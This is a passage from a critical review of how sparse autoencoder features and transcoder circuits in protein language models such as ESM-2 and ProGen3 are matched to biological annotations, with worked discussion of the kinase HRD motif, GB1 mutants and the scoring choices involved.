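Raising the threshold removes stray firings but also loses some domains. Simon and Zou keep the threshold with the highest F1, here 0.5. They do this for every pair of feature and concept, and call a pair a match if its F1 exceeds 0.5 in both the validation and test sets.

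They also used these scores to choose the autoencoders. For each layer of ESM-2, they trained 20 autoencoders with different settings and scored them on a fifth of the validation set, where 135 concepts were common enough to use. For each autoencoder, they took the best F1 that any feature achieved on each concept and averaged these over the concepts. They kept the autoencoder with the highest average in each layer. The published autoencoders are therefore the ones whose features best matched Swiss-Prot annotations. This procedure would have rejected an autoencoder that captured more unrecorded biology but fewer recorded domains.

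### What counting recall by domain repairs, and what it costs

Tyrosine recombinases are enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Feature 7653 in the fourth layer fires on two conserved positions in their domains. The test set contains 45 of these domains, and the feature never fires outside them, so its precision is 1.0. It fires on only 90 of their roughly 8,200 residues, so its recall per residue is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02, which would make the feature look useless. But it fires in all 45 domains, so its recall and F1 per domain are both 1.0.

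The second result is closer to what a biologist would say about this feature. In *RumiFold*, most labeled features, like this one, detect a family or domain but fire on only a few residues of each member. Under ordinary recall, almost all of them would fail because they cover so few residues, however well they pick out the family.

When recall is counted per domain, a feature needs to fire on only one residue in each domain to reach full recall. Suppose three features each fire on one residue in every kinase domain and nowhere else. The first fires on the aspartate of the HRD motif, the second on a glycine of the glycine-rich loop, and the third on a buried leucine with no known function. All three score 1.0 for "Protein kinase". The score supports the claim that each feature picks out kinase domains, but not any claim about where in the domain it fires or why. Simon and Zou found such differences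 by eye among three kinase features with similar dictionary entries. One fires on a helix and strand just before the catalytic loop, while the others fire on separate regions near the loop.

The adjustment doesn't help concepts that cover a single residue, such as an active site, because each annotated stretch is only one residue long. As a result, a feature can be given a less specific name than it should have. Suppose a feature fires on all three residues of HRD in every kinase, and a concept consists of exactly the catalytic aspartates of kinases. One firing in three is on a labelled residue, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is exactly 0.5, which just fails the test. The same feature scores 1.0 against "Protein kinase", so a researcher who goes by the best score will call it a kinase detector, even though it specifically detects HRD.

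When domains are long, a feature can also easily reach high recall by domain through chance. A feature that fired on a random 1% of all residues would touch about 95% of domains 290 residues long, but only 1% of active sites. The score then relies almost entirely on precision to rule out such a feature. Precision is enough for the kinase domain, which takes up a small share of all residues, but it is less effective for broad concepts. If a concept covered 20% of all residues in long stretches, the random feature would have a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of about 0.33, two thirds of the F1 needed for a match.

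The cutoff is also lenient on precision. With a recall of 1, any precision above 1/3 passes, so a feature can match a concept even if most of its firings fall outside it. Simon and Zou report three features that matched the concept for the TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel (a barrel-shaped sheet that spans the outer membrane of some bacteria), with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to these receptors, while the other two respond to beta barrels in general. If the third feature fires on every receptor, its precision is about 0.44.

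F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable. *ProtSAE* (2025) follows Simon and Zou in scoring features by F1, but it uses the standard definition of recall, true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives, and picks the best of eight thresholds for each concept. A feature like 7653 would score very high under one definition of recall and very low under the other if both counted residues.

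### Features against neurons and shuffled models

Simon and Zou scored the individual neurons of ESM-2 in the same way, as well as autoencoders they had trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

| What they scored | Candidates per layer | Matches in the best layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features, shuffled model | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

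The journal version appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2025. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026), in *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for predicting the effects of mutations, cite it for 2,309 features, about 9% fewer than in the first preprint, against the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. The comparison with neurons hardly changes. The abstract of Simon and Zou's revised preprint adds a larger model, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, whose features match substantially more concepts than those of the small one.

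It isn't quite clear whether 2,548 is a number of features. If it is, it would be a quarter of the dictionary, but the first preprint also reports that fewer than 20% of features are labelled in every layer. The methods section describes counting pairs of feature and concept. If 2,548 is the number of pairs, a feature that matches both "Nudix box" and "Nudix hydrolase" is counted twice, which could explain the gap.

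Either way, 2,548 matches for at most 143 concepts in a layer come to about 18 per concept on average. Because recall is counted by domain, features that respond to different spots in the same kind of domain can all match it. So the number of matches mostly reflects how finely the autoencoder divides up domains that Swiss-Prot labels whole. The number of concepts is a better guide to how much recorded biology the features cover.

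The comparison with neurons also favours the autoencoder in two ways that have little to do with interpretability. First, a layer has 32 times as many features as neurons, which gives the autoencoder more chances to match each concept. As a share of candidates, 14% of neurons (46 of 320) matched a concept, against about 25% of features. Second, Simon and Zou scaled each neuron from its lowest value to its highest, so its most negative value became 0. A neuron that marked a domain by going strongly negative would look inactive there and miss the match. Features are never negative, so they avoid this problem. The gap between 15 and 143 concepts is wide enough that some of it is surely real, but a fairer test would use 10,240 random combinations of neurons instead of the 320 single neurons.

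A separate control, shuffling the model's weights, tests whether the autoencoder and the scoring would find matches regardless of what the model had learned. Simon and Zou repeated the whole pipeline on the shuffled copy, with six autoencoder settings per layer, and found no matches. Some features still detected single amino acids, because the lists of numbers that ESM-2 assigns to the twenty amino acids still differ after shuffling.

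This result rules out amino acid composition alone as the source of the matches, but the control is easy to pass. The shuffled model has lost everything that ESM-2 learned about protein families, so its features cannot favour any family. Features of the real model favour families, and a family's members share many properties, such as a fold, a cofactor, an active site and a typical length. A feature that responds to any one of these can match the labels for the others. The shuffled control cannot measure how often that happens.

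### Choosing the best of 10,240 features

Simon and Zou report how well the features capture a concept by taking the feature with the highest F1. With 10,240 features and five thresholds, each concept has 51,200 F1 scores in every layer, and the highest of so many will overstate how well that feature matches the concept.

Suppose, as an invented example, that no feature is related to some rare concept, and that each would score 0.20 on an unlimited number of proteins. On a small sample, chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single feature picked in advance will usually score between 0.10 and 0.30, but the best of 10,240 will score about 0.39 on average, nearly double its true value. On new proteins, the same feature will score about 0.20. Real features are correlated, which reduces the effective number of tries, but scores for rare concepts are noisy. A concept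 can enter the evaluation with only 11 domains, in which case a single domain changes recall by nine percentage points.

Simon and Zou choose the feature and the threshold on the validation set and report the score of that choice on the test set. This removes most of the bias from selecting the best score, because luck on the validation set doesn't carry over to the test set. The count of matches is also protected, since a pair must score above 0.5 on both sets.

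But the two sets are not fully independent, because Simon and Zou split the proteins at random. Swiss-Prot holds many near-copies of the same protein from related species, and a random split puts some in each half. Bulloni and colleagues describe the same problem in programs that predict the effects of mutations, some of which did much worse once overlapping genes were removed from the test data. They recommend grouping proteins by sequence similarity, for instance above 50%, and assigning whole groups to one side or the other. The problem is milder for InterPLM, because the labels are used only to choose among the features, not to train them. Still, if many of the 45 tyrosine recombinases were close relatives, they would provide far fewer than 45 independent pieces of evidence.

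A permutation test is another way to guard against chance matches. The researcher moves each annotation to a random place in the same protein, repeats the entire search over all features and thresholds, and records the best score. Many repetitions show how high the best score can get by chance, and a real match should beat nearly all of these scores. Each repetition has to include the full search, because shuffling annotations for the winning feature alone would not account for the 51,200 tries it took to find that feature.

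Such a test would also control for recognition of the protein's family, which the shuffled model does not. Moving the labels within a protein leaves its family unchanged, so a feature that only recognises the family would score about as well on the moved labels as on the real ones, at least where the concept covers most of the protein. Simon and Zou used permutations to test a separate question, whether a feature's activations cluster in the folded structure. For 100 proteins per feature, they compared activation within 6 Å of the feature's peak before and after random reshuffling. For the concept scores, they relied on the test set and the shuffled model.

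*RumiFold* compares each feature with an untrained dictionary of the same size and labels the feature only if it scores higher on held-out proteins. The untrained dictionary applies random directions to the real model's activations, so it has as many candidate features as the trained one and access to the same information about protein families. This makes it a stricter baseline than a shuffled model. But the comparison tests whether the autoencoder's training helped, and a high score from the untrained dictionary would not explain why the model's activations contain the concept.

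### The 290 concepts without a feature

Of the 433 concepts, 143 had a matching feature somewhere in the six layers. The other 290 had none, possibly because the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 never learned them. Results for larger models support this explanation, including those for the 650-million-parameter model in the revised preprint. Yang, Yang and Parsan also found, in *Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Interpret Protein Structure Prediction*, that autoencoders on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 capture significantly more biological concepts than those on smaller models. Part of the increase could come from the dictionary, since a bigger model may come with a bigger dictionary, which gives each concept more chances of a match. Yang and colleagues also use a nested design called a Matryoshka autoencoder, which arranges features in a hierarchy and may be better at keeping a broad feature alongside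 its narrower versions.

The mix of matched concepts also seems to reflect the metric. Of the 143, 97 are domains, 19 are "regions" (Swiss-Prot's catch-all for stretches of interest), 10 are motifs, and only three are active sites and two modified residues. None come from Swiss-Prot's binding-site field, even though the abstract mentions binding sites among the concepts found. Helices, strands, turns, sugar attachments and lipid attachments are also missing, although the evaluation included all of these annotation types.

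The missing types tend to be labels that cover many unrelated proteins. ATP-binding residues, for example, occur in kinases, helicases and membrane transporters, and the surrounding sequence differs in each. Suppose four features each detect the ATP-binding residues of one family perfectly, and the four families are equally common. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4 and it doesn't match the label, although the four together find every site. A feature with perfect precision needs a recall above 1/3 to match, so a concept that the model splits among several features can fail the check even though the model represents all of it.

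Active sites show the same pattern. Swiss-Prot uses the note "Proton acceptor" for catalytic residues in many unrelated enzymes, including the aspartate of HRD in kinases. This note is not among the three matched active sites. Yet when Simon and Zou had a language model describe feature 8704 from its top proteins, the description mentioned proton acceptors in protein kinases. A feature for kinase proton acceptors cannot score well on this label, because the label also covers proton acceptors in other enzymes.

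*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* gives direct evidence of such splitting for helices. Its autoencoders, trained on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, learned several helix features instead of a general one. Some fire only at the start of a helix, others only when the helix is buried or long enough. One fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, and barely at all on similar helices elsewhere. In most layers, a linear classifier trained on all the features predicted helices and strands better than one trained on the model's raw activations. So not finding a feature that matches helices is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept, although the smaller ESM-2 may have learned less about helices.

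Some failures come from how Swiss-Prot labels repeated domains. When a protein has several copies of a domain, curators number them, and the evaluation treats each number as a separate concept, so the matched list has separate entries for "Fibronectin type-III 1" and "Fibronectin type-III 2". A perfect detector of fibronectin domains fires on every copy. In proteins with two copies, only half its firings fall on copy 1, so for that concept its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. With three copies, precision drops to 1/3 and F1 to 0.5, which no longer passes. With four copies, F1 is 0.4. Concepts for a fourth or fifth copy were therefore almost impossible to match, however well the model represented the domain.

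Gaps in the annotations also lower precision. For example, Simon and Zou judged that one protein's unlabelled Nudix box was a missing label. It is unknown how the 290 divide among these causes. Merging the numbered copies, allowing small groups of features to match a concept together, and rescoring the same dictionaries would give part of the answer with little effort. The concepts still unmatched would be a better measure of what the small model and its autoencoder lack. It would also help to report coverage by type of annotation, as *RumiFold* does for 179 domain, repeat and motif concepts, 141 binding-site concepts and 69 active-site concepts, because a single total hides the differences between types.

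### Scoring whole proteins: families and Gene Ontology terms

Two other groups score features against properties of the whole protein. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* introduced InterProt (a tool for viewing features, not to be confused with the InterPro database) and a test for features specific to a protein family. For each feature, the test finds the Swiss-Prot protein with the highest activation, looks up that protein's InterPro family, and measures how well the feature's activation predicts membership in that family. It tries nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and classifies the feature as family-specific if its F1 exceeds 0.7 on held-out proteins.

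This design makes far fewer comparisons than InterPLM. It tests each feature against one family at nine thresholds, while InterPLM tests each feature against 433 concepts at five thresholds. It also clusters Swiss-Prot at 30% sequence identity before splitting it, so close relatives can't appear on both sides of the split. Both are improvements, and the cutoff is also stricter. One weakness is that the top protein alone determines the family. If that protein is an outlier, a good feature gets tested against the wrong family and fails.

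The number of family-specific features found depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. With a dictionary of 4,096 features and 64 active at each residue, family-specific features were most common in the early to middle layers of the model and became rarer toward the last layers. Allowing fewer active features at each residue produced more family-specific features, as did using a larger dictionary.

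Scoring by protein doesn't capture where in the sequence a feature fires, so the InterProt team describes that separately, without using a database. A "point" feature typically fires on one residue at a time, a "short motif" feature on a run of fewer than 20, and a "whole" feature on more than 80% of the sequence. The three imaginary kinase features would all count as kinase-specific under the family test and as points under the pattern rules. Someone would still have to look at the positions to tell the aspartate from the leucine.

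In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) compared features with Gene Ontology terms. They trained autoencoders and transcoders on ESM-2's representations of whole proteins and of single residues. Many of the protein-level features were closely associated with terms at all levels of the hierarchy, from general to very specific. According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the expanded representation had 20,000 nodes, and the researchers used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to compare the features with each protein's known function, family and location in the cell.

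The hierarchy helps when features differ in breadth. A feature for all kinases and a feature for tyrosine kinases can each match a term of about the right breadth, while both would get the same label from the flat list of 433 concepts. But a protein that has a specific term also has the general terms above it, so one good match produces several more, and the number of associated terms overstates the number of separate findings.

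An association is also a weaker result than a high F1. Suppose 250 proteins in a set of 25,000 have some term, and a feature fires on 1,000 proteins, 100 of which have it. That is ten times the 10 expected by chance, and the association is highly significant, but the precision is 0.10, the recall 0.40 and the F1 only 0.16. A researcher who named the feature after the term would be describing only a tenth of the proteins it fires on.

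## Reading a circuit against known motifs: the protein kinase domain

An F1 score measures how well one feature matches one annotation, but a circuit has many features. Researchers usually name them by hand, comparing where each one fires with what biologists know about the protein. Tsui and colleagues did this for the protein kinase domain in the smallest ESM-2 model, using their framework, ProtoMech.

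### How ProtoMech builds a circuit

ProtoMech imitates the MLPs of ESM-2's six layers with one cross-layer transcoder. For a given residue and layer ℓ, let x(ℓ) be the list of 320 activations that enter the MLP. The transcoder first computes the strengths of 3,200 features,

a(ℓ) = TopK( E(ℓ)·(x(ℓ) − b(ℓ)) + c(ℓ) ),

where E(ℓ) is a learned matrix, b(ℓ) and c(ℓ) are learned offsets, and TopK keeps the 16 strongest values and sets the rest to zero. It then predicts the MLP's output as

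ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ) + b(ℓ).

Each matrix D(k→ℓ) converts the features of layer k into a contribution to the output of layer ℓ. A feature that detects HRD in layer 3 can therefore contribute directly to the outputs of layers 3, 4, 5 and 6. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real output y(ℓ), summed over the layers, plus a smaller term that discourages features that never fire. Six layers need 21 of these matrices, so the transcoder has about 28 million parameters, 3.5 times as many as the model it imitates.

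To define the task a circuit explains, Tsui and colleagues cluster Swiss-Prot proteins at 30% sequence identity and look up their InterPro families. For each family with at least 50 proteins, they add four times as many proteins from outside it. Their classifier, called a probe, is a logistic regression on the final MLP output averaged over each protein's residues. F1 is calculated over whole proteins. A family of 50 gives 250 proteins, and the held-out tenth contains only about five family members, which are used both to choose features and for the final test. Scores for single small families are therefore noisy, and averages across families are more reliable.

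Next, they feed the probe the transcoder's version of the final MLP output instead of the real one.

| Source of the final MLP output | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| ESM-2 itself | 0.92 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, all 19,200 features | 0.82 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, circuits of about 150 features | 0.73 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer, all features | 0.50 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer, circuits | 0.49 |

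For comparison, a classifier that accepted every protein would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. The separate transcoders' scores are not much higher, so the cross-layer version has a large advantage. But its score of 0.82 comes from a hybrid in which ESM-2 still supplies the attention outputs. These contain information that ESM-2's own MLPs computed in earlier layers, so the transcoder does not have to reproduce it. When Tsui and colleagues computed attention from the transcoder's reconstructions, errors built up from layer to layer and performance fell substantially.

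To choose the features of a circuit, they multiply each feature's activation by the gradient of the probe's output with respect to that activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the probe's output rises by 0.3 per unit, the product is 0.6, which estimates how much the output would fall without the feature. They sum the absolute values of these products over the family members in the validation set and rank the features by the total. Then they add features 32 at a time until the circuit reaches the 70% target, or the score of the full transcoder if that is lower, with a cap of 1,000 features.

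This procedure finds a small set of features that is sufficient for the probe, but it doesn't show that each one is necessary. Because the ranking uses absolute values, a feature that pushes the probe away from "kinase" ranks as high as one that pushes equally hard towards it. The sum also covers only family members, so a feature that fires on one amino acid in every protein can rank high in the kinase circuit without helping to distinguish kinases from other proteins.

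An F1 close to the model's also doesn't mean that the circuit and the model agree on each protein. In families where ESM-2 scores below 0.5, the circuits score higher on average, 0.43 against the model's 0.39. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the sparse features filter out noise. That may be right, but a circuit that outperforms the model no longer describes how the model behaves.

### Five features in a fruit fly kinase

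The kinase circuit explains a probe for the InterPro entry IPR000719, "Protein kinase domain". To show what the circuit's features respond to, Tsui and colleagues ran a single protein, UniProt entry P83104, through the transcoder. Ensembl's *Tak1-like 1* links this entry to the fruit fly gene Takl1. Tsui and colleagues name five features, identifying each by layer and number.

| Feature | Name | Role that Tsui and colleagues suggest |
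|---|---|---|
| L1/1582 | Arginine | Building block for catalysis; contributes directly to L3/1918 |
| L3/1918 | HRD motif | Catalytic loop, which binds the target protein |
| L5/1774 | ATP-binding site | Pocket where ATP docks |
| L5/826 | Glycine-rich loop | Anchors ATP during catalysis |
| L6/886 | Serine | Possibly the serine that receives the phosphate |

In their interpretation, early layers detect single amino acids, middle and later layers combine them into motifs, and the last layer returns to single amino acids.

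Tsui and colleagues name the features using four kinds of evidence. They note which residues of Takl1 each feature fires on, compare them with the ten Swiss-Prot proteins that activate the feature most strongly, project the activations onto the protein's structure, and look up what those residues do in the literature. This is good evidence of where a feature fires most strongly. However, they do not count the kinases that the feature misses or the other proteins in which it fires more weakly, and they do not report an F1 score against a Swiss-Prot concept.

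The HRD feature has the best-supported name. At the chance rate of one HRD in 14,600 positions, Swiss-Prot's 209 million residues should contain about 14,000 copies unrelated to kinases. A feature that responded only to the three letters would usually have some of these in its top ten. If the top ten are all kinases, the feature must respond to the surrounding sequence too. The top ten can show whether the feature needs all three letters only if some of them have a different letter in the middle. An HRD feature has also turned up in Boltz-1, which predicts structures and is not a language model.

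The two names in layer 5 overlap, since the glycine-rich loop is part of the ATP-binding site. The circuit diagram shows a few stretches of Takl1, including a serine near the start, the loop (GAGSGG), the pairs VI and RA around positions 66 to 73, and HRD, but not lysine 38, the counterpart of the lysine that holds ATP in Akt1. If L5/1774 fires on VI and RA, it fires on residues that PROSITE's kinase rule does not label as binding ATP, though they could still lie near the pocket. A useful check would be to compare its activations with the residues that touch ATP in an experimental kinase structure. Testing L5/1774 on helicases, which bind ATP with a different fold, would show whether to call it "ATP-binding site" or "this part of a kinase".

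There is little direct evidence of Takl1's function. The Yeast Resource Center lists its kinase activity based on sequence similarity and an author's statement, and its ATP binding based on automatic annotation alone. Each role in the table is therefore inferred from better-studied kinases through the alignment.

### The arginine feature and the serine feature

Tsui and colleagues describe arginines as essential building blocks for catalytic activity. Takl1 has 29 arginines in its 393 residues, but only one is in the HRD motif. A feature that fires on arginine in general gives no information about catalysis at the other 28.

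Even the arginine in HRD, which helps to switch the kinase on, is hard to call essential. *Mutations in the Catalytic Loop HRD Motif Alter the Activity and Function* reports that replacing it with alanine in the yeast kinase PKA leaves only 10.5% of normal activity, but the yeast remains viable. Many kinases also lack this arginine. *Repertoire of Protein Kinases Encoded in the Genome of Takifugu rubripes* (2012) counts 519 probably functional kinases in the pufferfish fugu, and 112 of them have another residue before the catalytic aspartate. SteC, a kinase made by *Salmonella* bacteria, probably also lacks the arginine, as *Salmonella effector kinase SteC is activated by phosphorylation at Serine 379* argues from its sequence and predicted structure.

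On a more modest reading, the link from L1/1582 to L3/1918 has a positive weight because R is the middle letter of the string HRD, whatever the arginine does in the enzyme. Detecting any motif requires information about where its letters are.

The bigger problem is with the serine feature. Tsui and colleagues offer "one possible explanation", that Takl1 is a serine/threonine kinase and so ESM-2 might use the context from earlier layers to locate the specific serine required for phosphorylation. But "serine/threonine" describes the residues that the enzyme modifies in other proteins, and the RCSB PDB entry on the domain classifies protein kinases by this substrate specificity. The serine that Takl1 phosphorylates would normally be in a different protein, whose sequence ESM-2 never receives.

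The explanation could still hold if L6/886 fired much more strongly on serine 160 than on the protein's other 19 serines. Many kinases are themselves switched on by a phosphate on a serine, threonine or tyrosine, most often in the activation loop, as *On the molecular mechanisms of mitotic kinase activation* describes. Between the DFG motif and the end of its activation loop, Takl1 has three threonines and only one serine, at position 160. The drawing does not include serine 160, though. The two serines it does include are near the start of the protein and in the glycine-rich loop.

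The choice of task also counts against the explanation. IPR000719 covers both tyrosine kinases and serine/threonine kinases, so the probe has to accept both. A feature that located the phosphorylated serine would not help it recognize tyrosine kinases.

It seems more likely that L6/886 is not specific to kinases. ESM-2's last layer has to turn everything computed so far into a prediction of one of twenty amino acids, so one would expect to find detectors of single amino acids there. The probe also averages the final MLP output over the whole protein, so a serine detector's average roughly measures how much serine the protein contains, which could help a little in identifying almost any family.

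The other family circuit that Tsui and colleagues describe supports this view. It concerns a large superfamily of domains that bind NADP+, a molecule that carries electrons, and the example protein is the metalloreductase STEAP3. A layer 1 feature that fires on phenylalanine (L1/967) contributes to L4/53, which they name after the Rossmann fold, the alternating strands and helices that hold NADP+. L4/53 contributes to L5/1338, which they name after the NADP+ pocket. Another feature, L5/1109, fires on the binding sites for NADP+ and the related molecule FAD. In the last layer, L6/2198 fires on phenylalanine again. No enzyme class here is named after phenylalanine, and Tsui and colleagues give the simpler explanation that ESM-2 represents the details of individual residues again just before its prediction. That would also be enough to explain the serine feature in the kinase circuit.

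The names in the middle of the NADP+ circuit need a separate test. Many enzymes with a Rossmann fold use NAD+, which lacks one of NADP+'s phosphates. If L5/1338 fires just as strongly in those enzymes, it should be named after the fold's pocket rather than NADP+.

### The annotation sets the task and then checks the answer

Even if every component of the kinase circuit were named correctly, its agreement with known motifs would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the family label that defines the task and the motif annotations used to check the circuit come largely from the same alignments.

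InterPro labels a protein IPR000719 if it matches one of the entry's three kinase signatures, which give most weight to conserved positions such as the catalytic aspartate, the ATP-binding lysine and the glycines of the glycine-rich loop. The probe learns to predict this label. Attribution then picks out features that help the probe, and a researcher finds that some fire on the HRD motif and the glycine-rich loop.

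PROSITE's *Protein kinases signatures and profile* gives short patterns for recognizing protein kinases in two regions, the glycine-rich loop with its nearby lysine and the stretch around the catalytic aspartate. Its curators consider a protein that matches both almost certain to be a kinase. Takl1 matches both, with the loop pattern fitting residues 17 to 38 and the serine/threonine kinase pattern fitting residues 129 to 141. A text search with two patterns from before 2007 thus finds the same two stretches that L5/826 and L3/1918 mark.

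The annotations are not independent of one another either. PROSITE's *ProRule PRU00159* (2003) labels the aspartate "proton acceptor" only if it has already labelled an ATP-binding site in the same domain. It labels the ATP site if the lysine is in the expected place or the loop pattern matches. So for a kinase annotated by this rule, matches at the loop and at HRD do not separately confirm that the model represents how the enzyme works.

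Some of the finding still holds despite this objection. The probe received one yes-or-no label per protein and no positions. ESM-2 could have identified kinases from weak evidence spread over all 290 residues of the domain, with no feature that a biologist would recognise. The circuit is some evidence that ESM-2 has features localised at the conserved motifs, which a researcher could not have learned from the labels alone.

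The circuit can't show that a feature that fires at a conserved motif represents catalysis. The label marks membership of the kinase family, so a probe trained on it would be right to accept probable pseudokinases, such as the 15 of fugu's 534 kinase-like sequences that lack the critical aspartate. A useful check would be to run the circuit on such proteins and see which features stop firing. If the probe still classifies them as kinases when L3/1918, the HRD feature, doesn't fire, that feature is one of several ways to recognise the family.

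### GB1, where the task comes from an experiment

Tsui and colleagues also built circuits that avoid this circularity at the first step. They used 12 experiments in which biologists had made hundreds or thousands of mutants of one protein and measured how well each worked. The probe here is a small neural network that predicts the measured values, so it doesn't use family labels. The rank correlation between predictions and measurements averaged 0.50 for ESM-2, 0.41 for the transcoder with all its features, and 0.38 for circuits of about 167 features.

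Their worked example is GB1, a domain of a streptococcal protein that binds antibodies. Tryptophan 43 helps hold the core of the domain together and also touches the antibody. In the normal protein, L1/249 fires on this tryptophan and contributes to L3/3027 and L6/1610. They name L3/3027 for the hydrophobic contact between tryptophan 43 and leucine 5, and L6/1610 is a second tryptophan detector. Biologists had described that contact in an experimental structure long before, so the name is better supported than anything in Takl1.

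They then compared two mutants. W43Q, which replaces the tryptophan with glutamine, binds badly. In this mutant, both tryptophan detectors stop firing and L3/3027 weakens. Tsui and colleagues take the loss of the detectors' activity as confirming the loss of a binding site, but removing the tryptophan would stop them firing whether or not it impaired binding. The weakening of L3/3027 is hardly more informative, because the mutation removes one of the two residues that feature responded to. The other mutant, A24W, binds well. In it, a new feature, L6/3029, fires on inward-facing hydrophobic residues, and Tsui and colleagues suggest that the bulky tryptophan packs the core more tightly. This is a real hypothesis about the protein, because it doesn't follow from the feature's definition.

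The experiment behind this example measured binding for 1,045 single mutants of GB1, so it would be easy to plot the activation of L3/3027 or L6/3029 against binding for all of them. If the names are right, the activations should follow stability and binding even among mutants that keep tryptophan 43. The example can't show this with only two mutants, chosen because one was known to be good and the other bad.

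Tsui and colleagues also changed the activations in some of these mutation circuits to design new variants, which is closer to a causal test. They did not do this for the kinase or NADP+ circuits.

### Which features and circuits get drawn

The drawings start from the five most active features in each layer, so they show at most 30 of a typical circuit's 150 features. The published kinase circuit has five named features. The drawings omit the most from the last layers, where circuits have most of their features. If 80 of a circuit's 150 features were in layer 6, the drawing would leave out at least 75.

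The drawing also ranks features by the size of their activation in one protein, whereas the circuit was built by ranking them by their estimated contribution to the probe. A feature can be very active and contribute little, so the drawing doesn't show how much of the circuit's F1 depends on the HRD feature. Removing L3/1918 from the circuit and recomputing F1 over the whole family would measure this directly.

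The choice of circuits was also selective. In a footnote, Tsui and colleagues explain that they picked the published findings for "annotation availability" and to cover several layers, and that the examples are by no means exhaustive. This is a sensible way to illustrate a method, but it makes the examples useless for estimating how often circuits match known biology. Yet in their conclusion they describe the circuits as "consistently overlapping with known biological motifs". If ProtoMech produced circuits for 1,000 families and a biologist could make sense of only 5% of them, there would still be 50 convincing examples to choose from. Two or three of those would look just like two or three from a collection in which every circuit made sense.

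An unbiased estimate would start with a random sample of families. Someone would try to name every feature in each circuit, not only the most active ones, ideally without knowing which family the circuit was for, and would report how many they could not name. This is slow, which is probably the main reason nobody has done it at scale. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on human interpretation limits how much they can analyse.

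The paper also acknowledges that the ability to label circuits is "bounded by the current state of biological knowledge", and that some circuits may govern mechanisms that biologists have not yet characterised well. Such a circuit could have the same F1 and number of features as the kinase circuit, but it would be missing from the paper because there was no known motif to compare it with.

### The same kinase in ProGen3

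In *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues (2026) extended the method to ProGen3, a model that generates proteins one residue at a time. They call the extended method ProGenMech. The ProGen3 model they studied has 112 million parameters and ten layers. Each layer has a set of smaller networks in place of an MLP, and each residue's activations pass through only some of them.

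ProGenMech finds generation circuits by selecting features that bring the transcoder's probability distribution over the next amino acid close to ProGen3's own. This defines the task without a probe or InterPro labels, which is an improvement on the ProtoMech family circuits. Annotations are used only afterwards, when someone names the features.

The transcoder imitates ProGen3 less well than one might expect from the ESM-2 scores. Tsui and colleagues gave it the first 80% of a real protein, let it generate the rest, and had ProGen3 score the result. On average, each generated residue was 60% as probable under ProGen3 as the residues that ProGen3 generates itself. Circuits of about 719 features reached 58%. Separate transcoders for each layer reached about 57%, so the cross-layer design has almost no advantage here, though it had a large one in ESM-2.

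The kinase example uses Takl1 again and traces two predictions, the aspartate that completes HRD and the glycine that completes DFG. In the HRD circuit, two early features that fire on arginine, L1/3183 and L2/1754, contribute to L5/1090, which is named for the catalytic loop. L5/1090 contributes to L7/2070, which marks HRD and parts of the ATP-binding site. The largest estimated contribution comes from L8/897, the "HRD motif detector". The DFG circuit begins with phenylalanine detectors, and its largest contribution comes earlier, from L4/2366 in layer 4. It also includes L7/2070 and a layer 8 feature that marks the kinase domain's small lobe.

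The pattern resembles the one in ESM-2, with single letters first and motifs later, and it appears even though the task includes no family label. This is some evidence that the HRD feature in ESM-2 was not simply a product of the probe. The evidence would be stronger if the two analyses used different proteins, but both use Takl1. The ProGenMech paper says that it concentrates on kinases and the human protein GRB2 because they have abundant annotations.

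The name of L8/897 fits only two of the five top sequences printed for it. Those two contain HRD, while the other three contain HGD. PROSITE's patterns for kinases allow any amino acid between the histidine and the aspartate, so they describe the feature better than its name does. The same five sequences seem to appear elsewhere in the paper, where the three with HGD are labelled atypical protein kinases. A researcher who scored this feature against a list of HRD motifs would count those three as errors, although they may be correct detections of the catalytic loop.

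"Detector" is also a doubtful word for a feature in a model that works from left to right. When ProGen3 predicts the aspartate, it has received the sequence only as far as HR, so a feature that contributes to the prediction must be responding to the residues before the aspartate. A more accurate name would be something like "an aspartate comes next". The paper describes L8/897 as detecting the aspartate and L4/2366 as detecting the glycine of DFG, which confuses what the features respond to with what they help to predict.

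Residue positions also need checking. The ProGenMech paper puts Takl1's HRD motif at residues 133 to 135, but in the Yeast Resource Center's sequence it is at 131 to 133. A shift of two wouldn't mislead someone reading a drawing, but it would reduce a score against single-residue labels, such as the active site, to zero.

Replacing arginine 132 of Takl1 with glycine, so that the motif reads HGD, and running both models on the changed sequence could settle part of the naming question. If L8/897 stays active and ProGen3 still predicts the aspartate, the feature represents the catalytic loop in general. If L3/1918 in ESM-2 becomes inactive on the same sequence, the two "HRD" features respond to different things despite sharing a name.

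## Whether the model uses what the annotation names

Tsui and colleagues found features in ESM-2 that fire on the HRD motif and the glycine-rich loop, but they did not test whether changing those features changes the model's output. The kinase circuit therefore does not show whether ESM-2 uses them.

Readers can take a match with an annotation to support any of three claims. The weakest is that a feature correlates with the annotation, which an F1 score measures. A stronger claim is that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe trained on the model's activations can predict it in new proteins. The strongest is that the model relies on the property, so that changing how the activations represent it changes the output. A property can be decodable but of no use to the model, as amino acid identity was in Simon and Zou's shuffled copy of ESM-2.

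### Ablation and activation patching

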